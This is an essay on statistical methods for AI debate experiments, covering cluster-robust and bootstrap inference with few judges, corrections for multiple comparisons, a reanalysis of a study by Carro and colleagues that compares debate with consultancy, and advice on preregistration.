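Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method that resamples both judges and questions. The analyst draws judges and questions separately, each with replacement, and keeps the drawn judges' verdicts on the drawn questions. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example in which people respond to words. If the analyst draws a person twice and a word three times, that person's response to that word enters the resample six times. Pairs without data in the original study stay empty, so the method also suits studies in which judges saw only some of the questions.

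Owen compares the variance it produces with the true one. For an average of N scores, the true variance is

(ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_E²)/N

and the pigeonhole bootstrap gives approximately

[(ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_E²]/N

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between judges and between questions, and σ_E² is the residual variance. If all judges have equal workloads, ν_A is the number of verdicts per judge, and ν_B is the corresponding number for questions. The method counts the residual variance three times. Owen calls it mildly conservative, but he was thinking of data such as Netflix's 100 million film ratings, where ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films, so large that the residual hardly matters.

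The pigeonhole bootstrap's overestimate of the variance matters a lot in debate studies. In the earlier plan with 20 judges, 60 questions and 400 verdicts, the true standard error was 5.0 points, but the bootstrap would give about 7.6. A team that relied on it would have only about 16% power to detect a 10-point gap, instead of 52%. Adding another crossed factor, such as a panel of debaters, makes the overestimate worse. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) finds that with three factors the estimated variance can be about seven times too large in the extreme case where only the residual varies.

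No resampling scheme gets this exactly right. Owen cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that none can, even for a simple average in a complete and balanced table. But the error has a known form, because the pigeonhole bootstrap overshoots by about twice the variance that a naive bootstrap of single verdicts would give. Subtracting twice the naive variance brings the example back to 5.0 points. Owen's formulas also imply a shortcut that needs no resampling:

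Var(gap) ≈ variance clustered by judge + variance clustered by question − variance for independent verdicts

Both clustered variances include the noise in single verdicts, so adding them counts that noise twice, and the last term subtracts it once. In small studies the resulting variance estimate can be negative or implausibly low, in which case a cautious analyst uses the larger of the two clustered variances.

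### What goes wrong with few clusters

With few clusters, clustered standard errors are too small and bootstrap intervals are too narrow, for two reasons. First, the formula measures each judge's deviation from the average of the judges in the study, which is closer to them than the true average is. This makes the standard error about 5% too small with ten judges and 11% too small with five. Second, the Wald test's usual cutoff of 1.96 assumes the standard error is exact, but with ten judges it is typically off by about a quarter in either direction. If judges' gaps follow a normal distribution, the two problems together raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7% with 20 judges, 10% with ten and 15% with five.

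Cameron and colleagues used simulations to measure how the number of clusters affects the rate of false positives. For each number of clusters, they generated 1,000 datasets with 30 observations per cluster and tested a hypothesis that was true, so every rejection was a false positive. A sound test would reject the hypothesis in about 5% of the datasets.

| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
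|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the clusters | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Clustered standard error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Clustered standard error, jackknife version | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap for the standard error | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Cluster bootstrap for the t-statistic | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap for the t-statistic | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

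The two ordinary bootstraps in the table draw the same resamples but use them differently. The better one divides each resample's deviation from the original estimate by that resample's own standard error. The distribution of these ratios shows how much they vary when the standard error is unreliable, and it provides a cutoff to replace the usual 1.96.

The top row would be too pessimistic for most debate studies. In these simulations the explanatory variable and the errors both had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, far higher than any value assumed here for judges. When every judge sees both protocols equally often, the protocol is unrelated to the clusters. Cameron and colleagues also ran a version with ten clusters in which the explanatory variable was unrelated to them. Ignoring the clusters then gave 5.4% false positives, while the clustered standard error gave 10.3%. So with few judges,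 the standard correction can produce more false positives than ignoring the clusters. But that version assumed the same effect in every cluster. If debate helps some judges more than others, ignoring the clusters also gives too many false positives, as it did for the ten invented judges.

Small-sample corrections remove much of the trouble. The simplest multiplies the clustered standard error by √[J/(J − 1)] and uses a t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For the ten judges, that gives 5.77 points and p = 0.12, exactly the result of the linear model with random slopes. The jackknife version leaves out each judge in turn, recomputes the gap, and uses

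SE = √[(J − 1)/J × Σ (gap without judge j − gap)²]

With equal workloads, the jackknife version also gives 5.77 points. It becomes useful when a few judges supply most of the verdicts. With ten clusters, half of them five times as large as the others, Cameron and colleagues found false positive rates of 18.3% for the ordinary clustered standard error and 9.1% for the jackknife version. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, also conclude that the jackknife version usually gives the most reliable tests, although it can be too cautious. Debate studies are small enough to compute it quickly, and *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) solves the speed problem for very large datasets.

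### The wild cluster bootstrap

The method in the bottom row of the table keeps every judge and every question in place and changes the scores instead. For a debate study it works like this:

1. Divide the observed gap by its clustered standard error to get t.
2. Assume that the protocol makes no difference. Every verdict's predicted score is then the overall average, and its residual is the actual score minus that average.
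3. Toss a coin for each judge. On heads, leave all of that judge's residuals alone. On tails, reverse all their signs.
4. Add the residuals back to the average and compute t for these artificial scores, which needn't be 0 or 1.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-values at least as far from zero as the real one.

The wild cluster bootstrap reverses the signs of all of a judge's residuals together, which preserves any pattern of correlation among that judge's verdicts. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including it in most analyses of clustered data.

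The choice of method can determine the conclusion. Cameron and colleagues reanalysed a study of health insurance with eight years as clusters, testing whether the increase in coverage from a tax reform differed from 4 percentage points. The estimate was 5.5 points under every method, but the p-value was 0.04 with a normal distribution, 0.09 with a t-distribution, 0.07 with the wild cluster bootstrap and 0.21 with the ordinary cluster bootstrap, which they considered implausibly large.

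When a coin toss sets each judge's multiplier, five judges allow only 32 different datasets. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, cite work showing that drawing the multiplier from six values instead of two helps with 12 or fewer clusters. With five judges, that would raise the number of datasets to 7,776. They also warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable when very few clusters receive the treatment. Their own bias correction also has problems in that case and can give a negative variance. In one of their simulations with only two treated clusters, adding untreated clusters made little difference. A study in which two expert judges see debates and 50 others see consultancies would have the same problem, and no correction could fix it. No single method was best in all their simulations.

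### A sign-flip test on judges' gaps

When every judge sees both protocols, a much simpler test is available. It uses the gap between each judge's accuracy with one protocol and with the other. If the protocols are equally accurate, a judge who did 15 points better with debate could just as easily have done 15 points worse. The test therefore computes the average gap under every combination of plus and minus signs for the judges' gaps, and counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the real one.

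The signs of the ten invented judges' gaps can be combined in 1,024 ways. In 144 of these combinations, the average gap is at least 10 points from zero in either direction, so p = 144/1,024 = 0.14. The wild cluster bootstrap gives the same p-value here because, when workloads are equal and evenly divided between protocols, reversing the signs of a judge's residuals reverses that judge's gap. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes the similarity between the two methods.

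The number of judges limits how small the p-value can be. Five judges give 32 combinations of signs, and the all-plus and all-minus combinations both count even if debate helped every judge a great deal, so p cannot fall below 2/32 = 0.0625. Five judges can therefore never reach significance at the 5% level with this test, however many verdicts they give. Six judges can reach 2/64 = 0.031, but only if all six did better under the same protocol. If one of them has even a small gap in the other direction, p is at least 4/64 = 0.0625. Changing the sign of a zero gap has no effect, so six judges with one tie are no better than five. With seven judges, p can still reach 4/128 = 0.031 when one judge has a small gap in the other direction.

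The test treats judges as independent and assumes that, without an average benefit, gaps of +15 and −15 are equally likely. That symmetry can fail near 100% accuracy, where debate can raise a judge's accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review, describes a framework in which such tests remain approximately valid if the symmetry appears only as the sample grows. Collecting many verdicts per judge makes the chance error in each gap more symmetric, but it doesn't remove skew in how much debate truly helps different judges.

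A randomized design can replace the symmetry assumption. Suppose a coin toss decides for each judge which of two sets of questions comes with debates and which with consultancies. If the protocol never affects any verdict, the opposite toss would have changed only the sign of that judge's gap. In that case, the p-value is correct for any number of judges. But the test addresses a narrower claim, that debate changes nobody's answer to any question. A significant result would rule out that claim without showing that debate helps on average.

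In either form, the test generalizes only over judges, for the same reason as a bootstrap that resamples only judges.

Chandrahas's library includes a sign-flip test that tries every combination of signs for up to 12 items. It flips each item's difference separately, so an analyst who enters single verdicts as items will get a p-value that doesn't account for clustering by judge. The right input is one row per judge and protocol, with the judge in the item column and the share of correct verdicts as the score.

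### What radiology does with few readers and many cases

Medical imaging researchers have had the same problem for decades. To compare two ways of producing or displaying scans, they ask a handful of radiologists to read the same cases both ways, usually several weeks apart so that the radiologists forget the first reading. Experienced readers are expensive, but an archive can supply hundreds of cases. Researchers call these multi-reader, multi-case studies, and they nearly always want conclusions that apply to other readers and other patients.

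Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed a widely used analysis in 1995. It begins by reducing each reader's results to one accuracy figure per imaging method. With six readers and two methods, there are just 12 numbers, and the analysis treats them like measurements in an ordinary experiment with readers as subjects. But the 12 numbers are correlated because they come from the same cases. An unusually hard set of scans lowers all of them. For a comparison of two methods, the squared standard error of the difference is

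SE² = s²/J + 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃)

Here J is the number of readers and s² is the variance, across readers, of the difference in scores between the methods. Cov₂ is the covariance that shared cases create between the scores of two readers using the same method, and Cov₃ is the covariance between the scores of two readers using different methods. Researchers estimate both covariances by leaving out or resampling cases and recording how the readers' scores vary together.

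The first term alone would give the t-test on each reader's difference between methods. The second adds the variance from the choice of cases. If hard cases lower scores equally under both methods, Cov₂ equals Cov₃ and the second term is zero. If some cases suit one method better, readers using the same method score more alike than readers using different methods, and the term is positive. Suppose six readers' differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, Cov₂ is 0.0010 and Cov₃ is 0.0008. The standard error is then 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 from the readers' differences alone.

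Debate researchers can apply this reasoning directly. The second term plays the same role as V_Q/Q in the variance formula for crossed designs, and both a sign-flip test and a judge-only bootstrap leave it out. With this approach, a small panel can support a claim about new cases, as long as the analyst estimates how much the cases matter instead of assuming that they don't.

The formula is harder to apply to debate studies because it needs every reader to see every case under both methods, which debate judges can't do. Two debate judges may therefore judge the same question under the same protocol, judge it under different protocols, or have no question in common. In interactive debates, the judge's questions also change the transcript, whereas a scan is the same for every reader. The two-way clustered variance allows for incomplete overlap, so it is the closer equivalent for most debate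 studies.

### Choosing a method

Mixed-effects models are better when a study has few judges or few questions and the researchers want to generalize to other judges and questions, or when stories and transcripts add further layers of clustering. They estimate each source of variation separately, which the methods above can't do. The simpler methods make fewer assumptions and are still a useful check on the model. The cutoffs in the table are rough judgments based on the simulations above.

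| Design | Number of clusters | Suitable method | Allows for new questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges see both protocols | 5 judges or fewer | Report each judge's gap, since a sign-flip test can't reach the 5% level | No |
| Judges see both protocols, similar workloads | 6 to 12 judges | Sign-flip test or t-test on judges' gaps | No |
| Judges see both protocols, unequal workloads | About 10 to 30 judges | Jackknife standard error with a t-distribution, checked with a wild cluster bootstrap | No |
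| Judges see both protocols | More than 30 judges | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap | No |
| Each judge sees one protocol | Fewer than about 6 judges under either protocol | No reliable test | No |
| Each judge sees one protocol | More judges, in groups of similar size | Wild cluster bootstrap | No |
| One verdict per judge, shared questions or topics | More than 30 questions or topics | Standard error clustered by question or topic | Yes |
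| One verdict per judge, shared questions or topics | About 10 to 30 questions or topics | Wild cluster bootstrap by question or topic | Yes |
| Judges and questions crossed | More than 30 of each | Two-way clustered variance | Yes |
| Judges and questions crossed | Fewer of either, or further clusters such as stories | Mixed-effects model with random slopes and a small-sample remedy | Yes |

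## Comparing many protocols and subgroups

The methods described so far test a single accuracy gap. Most debate studies report several, because they compare more than two protocols, split judges into subgroups or score more than one outcome. Each extra test raises the probability that at least one result is significant by chance.

### How comparisons multiply

Four protocols form six pairs. If all four are equally accurate and the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

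1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

In a real study the six tests overlap, because each protocol's verdicts appear in three of them. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 20% with four groups of equal size. With five groups, which form ten pairs, it is about 29%. These figures, and all later ones in this section without a named source, are my own calculations.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. It greatly reduces power. A study with 80% power for one comparison has about 56% for the same comparison after correcting for six comparisons, and would need about 54% more independent verdicts to get back to 80%.

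Holm's procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer significant results. With six tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by six, the second by five and so on, and raises any adjusted value that falls below the previous one to match it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of even one false positive. The analyst multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank, counting from the smallest. Then, working from the largest p-value down, the analyst lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one for the next-larger p-value to match it.

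Here are both procedures applied to an invented study with four protocols, including one in which judges get no expert help.

| Comparison | p | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive debate and no help | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Interactive debate and consultancy | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Static debate and no help | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| Static debate and consultancy | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
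| Interactive and static debate | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Consultancy and no help | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

Four results are significant both without correction and with Benjamini–Hochberg, but only one is significant with Holm. The third p-value times four is 0.052, but Holm raises it to 0.055 to match the row above. Ties like this are common. When Chandrahas compared nine language models on one test, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking had the same Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.065.

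Holm is the better choice for a small number of protocol comparisons, since people will quote each result on its own and a false one could affect how a company trains its models. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through dozens of question types for a few worth studying again. Unlike Holm's, its guarantee depends on how the tests are related.

### What belongs in a family

Both corrections require researchers to define a family of tests, the set of comparisons over which they want to control false positives. In the invented study, the comparison of interactive debate with consultancy has an adjusted p-value of 0.055 if the family is all six pairs, and 0.033 if it is the three comparisons that involve consultancy. If the team named this comparison in advance as its single main test, no correction is needed and the p-value stays at 0.011.

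A team that chooses its family of tests after seeing these numbers can choose the answer it prefers. A reasonable rule is to group tests if a significant result in any one of them would lead to the same claim. If a team would claim that "debate works" after a significant result for either interactive or static debate, among either all judges or only sceptical ones, its family has at least four tests. A test of whether debates take longer than consultancies supports a different claim, so it can be left out of that family.

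Tests count toward a multiple-comparisons correction even if nobody reports them. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs of models because the software had tested all 36, although only the eight neighbouring pairs were of interest.

Some researchers object to correcting for multiple comparisons. They find it odd that the evidence on debate and consultancy should weaken because the team also tried two other protocols, when the verdicts are the same either way. I think they are right about a comparison that the team would have reported whatever it showed. But a correction is needed when the team reports the best of several comparisons, because the largest of the six noisy gaps between four protocols usually overstates the true difference.

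### Shrinking estimates instead of correcting p-values

A hierarchical model reduces that exaggeration by pulling each estimate toward the average. Suppose a team measures the gap between debate and consultancy in four subject areas and finds +14, +5, +2 and −1 points, each with a standard error of 6. The average is 5. The variance of the four estimates is 42. Sampling noise alone would produce a variance of 36, which leaves 6 for real differences between subjects. The model therefore keeps 6/42, or about 14%, of each estimate's distance from the average. The gap of 14 points shrinks to 6.3, and the gap of −1 rises to 4.1.

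The team gets a usable estimate for every subject this way, without having to define a family of tests or multiply p-values. Separate tests would have shown a significant gap in the first subject (p = 0.02) and no significant gap in the other three, and the team might have invented an explanation for that difference.

The random slopes described earlier do this for judges and questions. The method has the same weakness here, because four subjects are too few to estimate well how much subjects vary, so the amount of shrinkage is a rough guess. It also treats the groups as a sample from one population and pulls them towards a shared average. That is sensible for topics or types of judge, but harder to justify for consultancy, debate and majority voting, which are different procedures chosen deliberately. I'd use Holm for a short list of planned protocol comparisons and a hierarchical model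 for the subgroups.

### Choices that leave no trace

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if readers know how many tests there were. A team can score judges on their final verdicts, on the change from an earlier verdict or on their stated probabilities. It can exclude judges who finished too fast, using any cutoff it chooses. It can analyze all judges or only those who began with the wrong belief.

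These options quickly raise the chance of a false positive, even though they reuse the same data. An analyst who tests all judges and then each half of them separately has about an 11.5% chance of at least one false positive, instead of 5%.

A team can get a misleading p-value without being dishonest or running more than one test. If it notices that three odd judges spoil the result, finds a good reason to exclude them and runs a single test, then different data would have led it to different exclusions. The p-value is valid only if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like. Subgroups are especially tempting because a team can always explain the result. It could say that debate helped sceptics most because they had the most to learn, or least because they were too stubborn. The COVID-19 study's results for people with different beliefs raise this problem, and a later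 section examines them.

### One significant result and one that isn't

Researchers often compare two groups by testing each separately, but a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the groups differ. If debate improves accuracy significantly and consultancy doesn't, for example, that doesn't show debate is better. Gelman and Stern (2006) illustrate this in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant* with two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second is far from it, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is easily explained by chance.

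The problem also arises when p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares p = 0.2, which most people ignore, with p = 0.005, which most people find convincing. The two estimates lie about 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, a difference of 1.5. If they come from two identical experiments, testing the difference between them gives p ≈ 0.28.

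Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated 10,000 trials to measure how often testing each group's change separately suggests a difference that isn't there. Each trial measured two groups of 30 before and after treatment, and both groups improved by the same amount on average. In 37% of the trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's wasn't. A direct comparison of the groups, adjusted for the starting measurements, was significant in 4.6%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

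The rate depends on the power P of each group's test. With two groups, one test is significant and the other isn't with probability 2P(1 − P), which peaks at 50% when P is one half. The probability that some but not all tests are significant peaks at 75% with three groups and 94% with five.

One of their real examples is a widely publicised "anti-ageing" skin cream. The cream group's wrinkles improved significantly (p = 0.013) and the placebo group's did not (p = 0.11), but the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

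Debate researchers can avoid the mistake by testing the difference itself. Elasky and Nakasako, who used language models as judges, examined whether debate gains more than consultancy when the arguing model writes four speeches and submits the best one. In each of eight settings, they subtracted consultancy's gain from debate's and tested the difference. Three differences had p-values below 0.001, two favouring debate and one favouring consultancy. A fourth favoured consultancy by 1.9 points, with p = 0.009. They don't mention a correction for multiple comparisons in their post. That fourth p-value would rise to 0.045 with a Holm correction and 0.072 with Bonferroni, so the difference would be significant at the 0.05 level only with Holm.

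### A study with five conditions and 507 judges

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had more judges than any other human debate experiment discussed here, and it raises nearly every issue in this section. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After a debate or a consultancy, they chose again.

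The design fixes several weaknesses of earlier studies. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, which rules out carry-over between sessions. The first verdict shows what a judge would have said without help. The true side came first in half of the 200 debate transcripts and second in the rest. Carro and colleagues also corrected for multiple tests, calculated power beforehand and released their data and code.

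Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test as their main test. It excludes judges who gave the same verdict twice and checks whether the rest switched equally often in both directions. Some judges discussed the debate in a chat room before giving a third verdict. For this group, the team ran a sign-flip test on the total change in each room, so that judges who had influenced each other counted as one unit.

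| Condition | Judges | First verdict correct | Correct after debate or consultancy | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

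The p-values compare the two verdicts, except in the third row, where the questions differed and the test compares the final accuracy with 50%.

In the debate condition, 19 judges switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.003. Among those who later talked to other people, 21 switched from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. A plain McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so without the correction this result would also have been significant.

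### The comparison that is missing

Carro and colleagues conclude from these results that "debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not". Their evidence is one significant change and one non-significant change. Their methods include direct tests between protocols, but they report only one such test of accuracy for human judges, and it compares the two debate conditions in the second and third rows. They don't report one comparing debate with consultancy.

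The published percentages are enough to calculate one, and there are at least four sensible ways to do it.

| Comparison of debate with consultancy | Gap | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | −6 to +24 | 0.24 |
| Final accuracy, with equal weight for each general belief | 11 points | −4 to +26 | 0.14 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first verdicts | 12 points | −2 to +27 | 0.09 |
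| Change from first to final verdict | 19 points | +2 to +36 | 0.03 |

All four results favour debate, but their p-values range from 0.03 to 0.24 for the same 172 judges. With this flexibility, a team that preferred the last row could publish a significant result.

The analyses give different results because the two groups differed in accuracy before they read anything. Debate judges were right 41.3% of the time and consultancy judges 51.3%. This 10-point gap accounts for more than half of the 19-point difference in changes. Comparing changes assumes that consultancy's head start would have lasted in full, while comparing final accuracy alone makes no allowance for it. Adjusting for the first verdict uses the data to estimate how much of the head start would have lasted. Judges who were right at first were about 36 points more likely to be right at the end, so a 10-point head start would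 add about 3.6 points to final accuracy. Bland and Altman recommend this kind of adjustment, and I think the third row is the best estimate.

The low start also makes the improvement within the debate group look larger than it was. A group that scores badly by chance on a first measurement will usually score closer to average on a second, even without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* criticizes a trial that tested only changes within groups because that test doesn't account for it. Across all the human conditions, first verdicts were right 48.5% of the time. If judges who didn't know the answer partly guessed afresh the second time, up to 7 of the 16 points gained could be a return to that average.

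The judges who began with the wrong general belief fit this explanation well. In the debate condition, only 20% of them got the first verdict right, compared with 30% to 38% in the other conditions. Afterwards, 44% were right, in the middle of the range for such judges in the debate conditions.

Judges in the deliberation conditions also read a debate and gave a second verdict before any discussion began, so their verdicts provide a check on the debate result. The same procedure produced gains of 16, 11 and 4 points in the three groups. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. This is strong evidence that people improved after reading these debates, and the starting accuracy is no longer unusually low. The combined group's final accuracy is 10 points higher than consultancy's (p ≈ 0.11), or 11 points higher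 after adjusting for first verdicts (p ≈ 0.07). Adding more debate judges can only make this comparison somewhat more precise, because consultancy still has just 80 judges.

### Where the difference comes from

The switches also show who benefited.

| First verdict | Protocol | Judges | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Debate | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Wrong | Consultancy | 39 | 16 (41%) |
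| Right | Debate | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Right | Consultancy | 41 | 23 (56%) |

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from judges who were already right, because consultancy talked many of them out of the correct answer. That makes sense if consultants argue for the false statement about half the time and nobody answers them. This effect differs from the correction described in the title, and it may matter more for AI oversight because it suggests that debate protects people from being misled.

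I found this subgroup result by looking at the data, so it warrants the suspicion recommended above. A direct test of whether debate's advantage differs between the two kinds of judge gives p ≈ 0.004. This is better than comparing two separate p-values, but it doesn't correct for my having searched the data. I didn't use the judges in the two deliberation conditions to find the pattern, and debate affected them similarly. It corrected 35% of those who started wrong and misled 18% of those who started right, compared with 11% misled in the original group. There is no such check for the consultancy half of the pattern.

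Carro and colleagues handled one of their subgroup analyses well. To test whether debate helps less confident judges more, they split the judges at three different confidence levels and reported all three results. Less confident judges gained about 4 to 5 points more in each split, but no p-value was below 0.15, and the researchers called the evidence inconclusive.

They were less careful about whether the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. They take the nearly equal final accuracy in the second and third rows of the table of conditions as a sign that it does. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with losing much of the benefit. Accuracy in the third row also wasn't significantly above chance.

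### Whether the groups were comparable

These calculations all assume that debate and consultancy had the same kind of judges. Carro and colleagues describe randomly assigning judges to subtopics within each topic, but they don't describe random assignment to the five conditions. They refer to "five experiments" and changed the pay during the study. Consultancy judges earned an average of £11.48 an hour and debate judges £16.93. If the conditions ran on different days at different rates, they may have attracted different people, and the p-values would not account for that.

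In a properly randomized study, we would already know that chance produced the 10-point difference in first verdicts. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* gives this reason when it repeats the statistician Douglas Altman's 1985 advice never to test such differences. Without random assignment, a difference in recruitment could also have produced the 10-point gap. The test here gives p ≈ 0.19, which is compatible with chance but doesn't rule out a difference in recruitment.

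Besides the number of experts, the protocols differed in how judges interacted with them. Consultancy judges questioned their expert in a live chat, while debate judges read a finished transcript. This difference could explain some of the gap.

Exclusions add more uncertainty. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, excluding about 27%. They removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and where one general belief was too common, they randomly deleted some responses from people who held it. Random deletion only reduces the amount of data. The attention check is riskier because it came after the debate or consultancy. If struggling judges failed it more often after a dull debate than after a lively consultancy, debate would look better than it is. Suppose 27% were excluded from each condition, and those people would have scored 40% after debate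 and 50% after consultancy. Including them would cut the gap in final accuracy from 9 points to 4. The paper reports the total number of exclusions but not the number in each condition. The group sizes in its results also add up to 493, 14 fewer than the 507 reportedly kept.

All the questions come from ten topics. Carro and colleagues balanced the topics across judges, but balancing doesn't remove any variation between topics in how much debate helps. If debate's advantage varied between topics with a standard deviation of 15 points, the p-value for the adjusted gap would rise from 0.09 to about 0.15. The researchers resampled whole topics for the condition with a different final question, but not for the main debate result. A bootstrap over only ten topics would probably still understate the uncertainty, as the simulations by Cameron and colleagues showed.

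### Voting with the same judges

Voting produced the highest accuracy in the study. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had seen the same debate and took each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases have an adjusted p-value of 0.028, the same as the main debate result. The values may match because Holm's correction doesn't let adjusted p-values decrease as the raw p-values increase.

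These three findings are not independent, because the 216 voters came from the debate and deliberation conditions in the table. If the debate group did unusually well by chance, that would also raise the voting groups' results.

Simple arithmetic also predicts the size of the voting result. If each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). Across all judges who answered the question they had just seen debated, accuracy was 58.6%, which gives 63% for a majority of three. Voting turns a modest individual advantage into a larger advantage for the group, which could be very useful in practice, but it adds no evidence that debate caused the advantage.

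### Power for a test that never appears

Before collecting data, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, or 20 for each combination of protocol and general belief, for 80% power. This calculation was for testing whether the effect of the protocol depends on what judges believed beforehand (an interaction). They assumed a "medium" effect. For right-or-wrong scores near 50% accuracy, this means that the accuracy gap between judges with correct and incorrect beliefs typically differs from its average across protocols by about 25 percentage points.

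The paper doesn't report that interaction for its human judges. It reports changes within each condition, and its main conclusion is about the difference between debate and consultancy, so the power calculation covers neither comparison. If the true accuracies were 60% after debate and 50% after consultancy, the planned minimum of 40 judges per protocol would have given about 15% power to detect the difference in final accuracy. The final samples of 92 and 80 judges gave about 26%. Reaching 80% would take about 385 judges per protocol, or 770 for these two conditions, which is about 1.5 times the number the study kept for all five conditions.

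## Preregistering a debate study

A preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's design and planned analysis, made before the researchers see the data. It gives readers a list of the planned tests, and corrections for multiple comparisons depend on that list. Researchers can file one with a general registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, both named in *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*.

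A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone collects data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013. The journal guarantees publication whatever the result, provided the team follows the agreed methods. The team can later make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval.

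### What to settle before the first verdict

The plan should name one comparison and one outcome as primary. Even "the share of correct answers" can be scored in more than one way. Recchia and colleagues asked participants for probabilities and counted a response as correct if it gave the right answer more than 50%. A response of exactly 50% did not count as correct in their first experiment but counted as half correct in their second. Both rules are reasonable, so the plan should say which one applies.

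The plan should next state the smallest gap of interest, the numbers of judges, questions and verdicts, and the assumptions behind the power simulation. A team that has set the smallest gap of interest at 10 points can't later present a gap of 3 points as important. The plan should also explain how the team randomizes which judge sees which question under which protocol, ideally by attaching the script that makes the assignments.

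A preregistered model needs a fallback in case it can't be fitted properly. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues planned mixed-effects models with random effects for participants and questions, but some gave singular fits or didn't converge, so they also reported simplified models without the random effects. These simplified models treat a participant's four answers as unrelated. For the hypothesis that seeing arguments for both answers would increase accuracy, only the simplified model produced a result (p = 0.43). For the second experiment, they preregistered the conditions for moving to a simpler model.

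Exclusion rules should leave nothing to judgment. The first experiment excluded anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and the team recruited replacements until it had 192 people. These rules are precise, but the minimum time depends on behaviour after assignment, and people who had two extra arguments to read were probably more likely to meet it. A safer rule uses only information from before the first session. The plan also has to cover judges who quit halfway and sessions that crash.

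Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers can run and scale experiments with AI agents cheaply. A team using AI debaters can therefore regenerate its debates many times before a human reads one, and keep the prompts that make debate look best. Preregistering the model version, the prompts and the rule for generating transcripts prevents this.

### Learning, feedback and the order of sessions

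Judges get better with practice, especially if they learn the right answer after each session. Suppose a judge's accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 80% over 36 sessions and the protocol makes no difference. If the judge does 18 consultancies and then 18 debates, accuracy averages about 72.5% for consultancy and 77.5% for debate, a false gap of 5 points (my arithmetic, like all later figures here without a named source). Recruiting more judges wouldn't reduce this error, and the standard error wouldn't include it.

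Running both protocols throughout the study largely solves the problem. Each judge can work through blocks of four sessions, with two sessions under each protocol in random order. Practice then benefits both protocols equally on average. Carry-over between sessions remains, so feedback should follow the same rule under both protocols. Withholding feedback until the end limits learning, although a team that wants to know how experienced judges perform may prefer to give it earlier.

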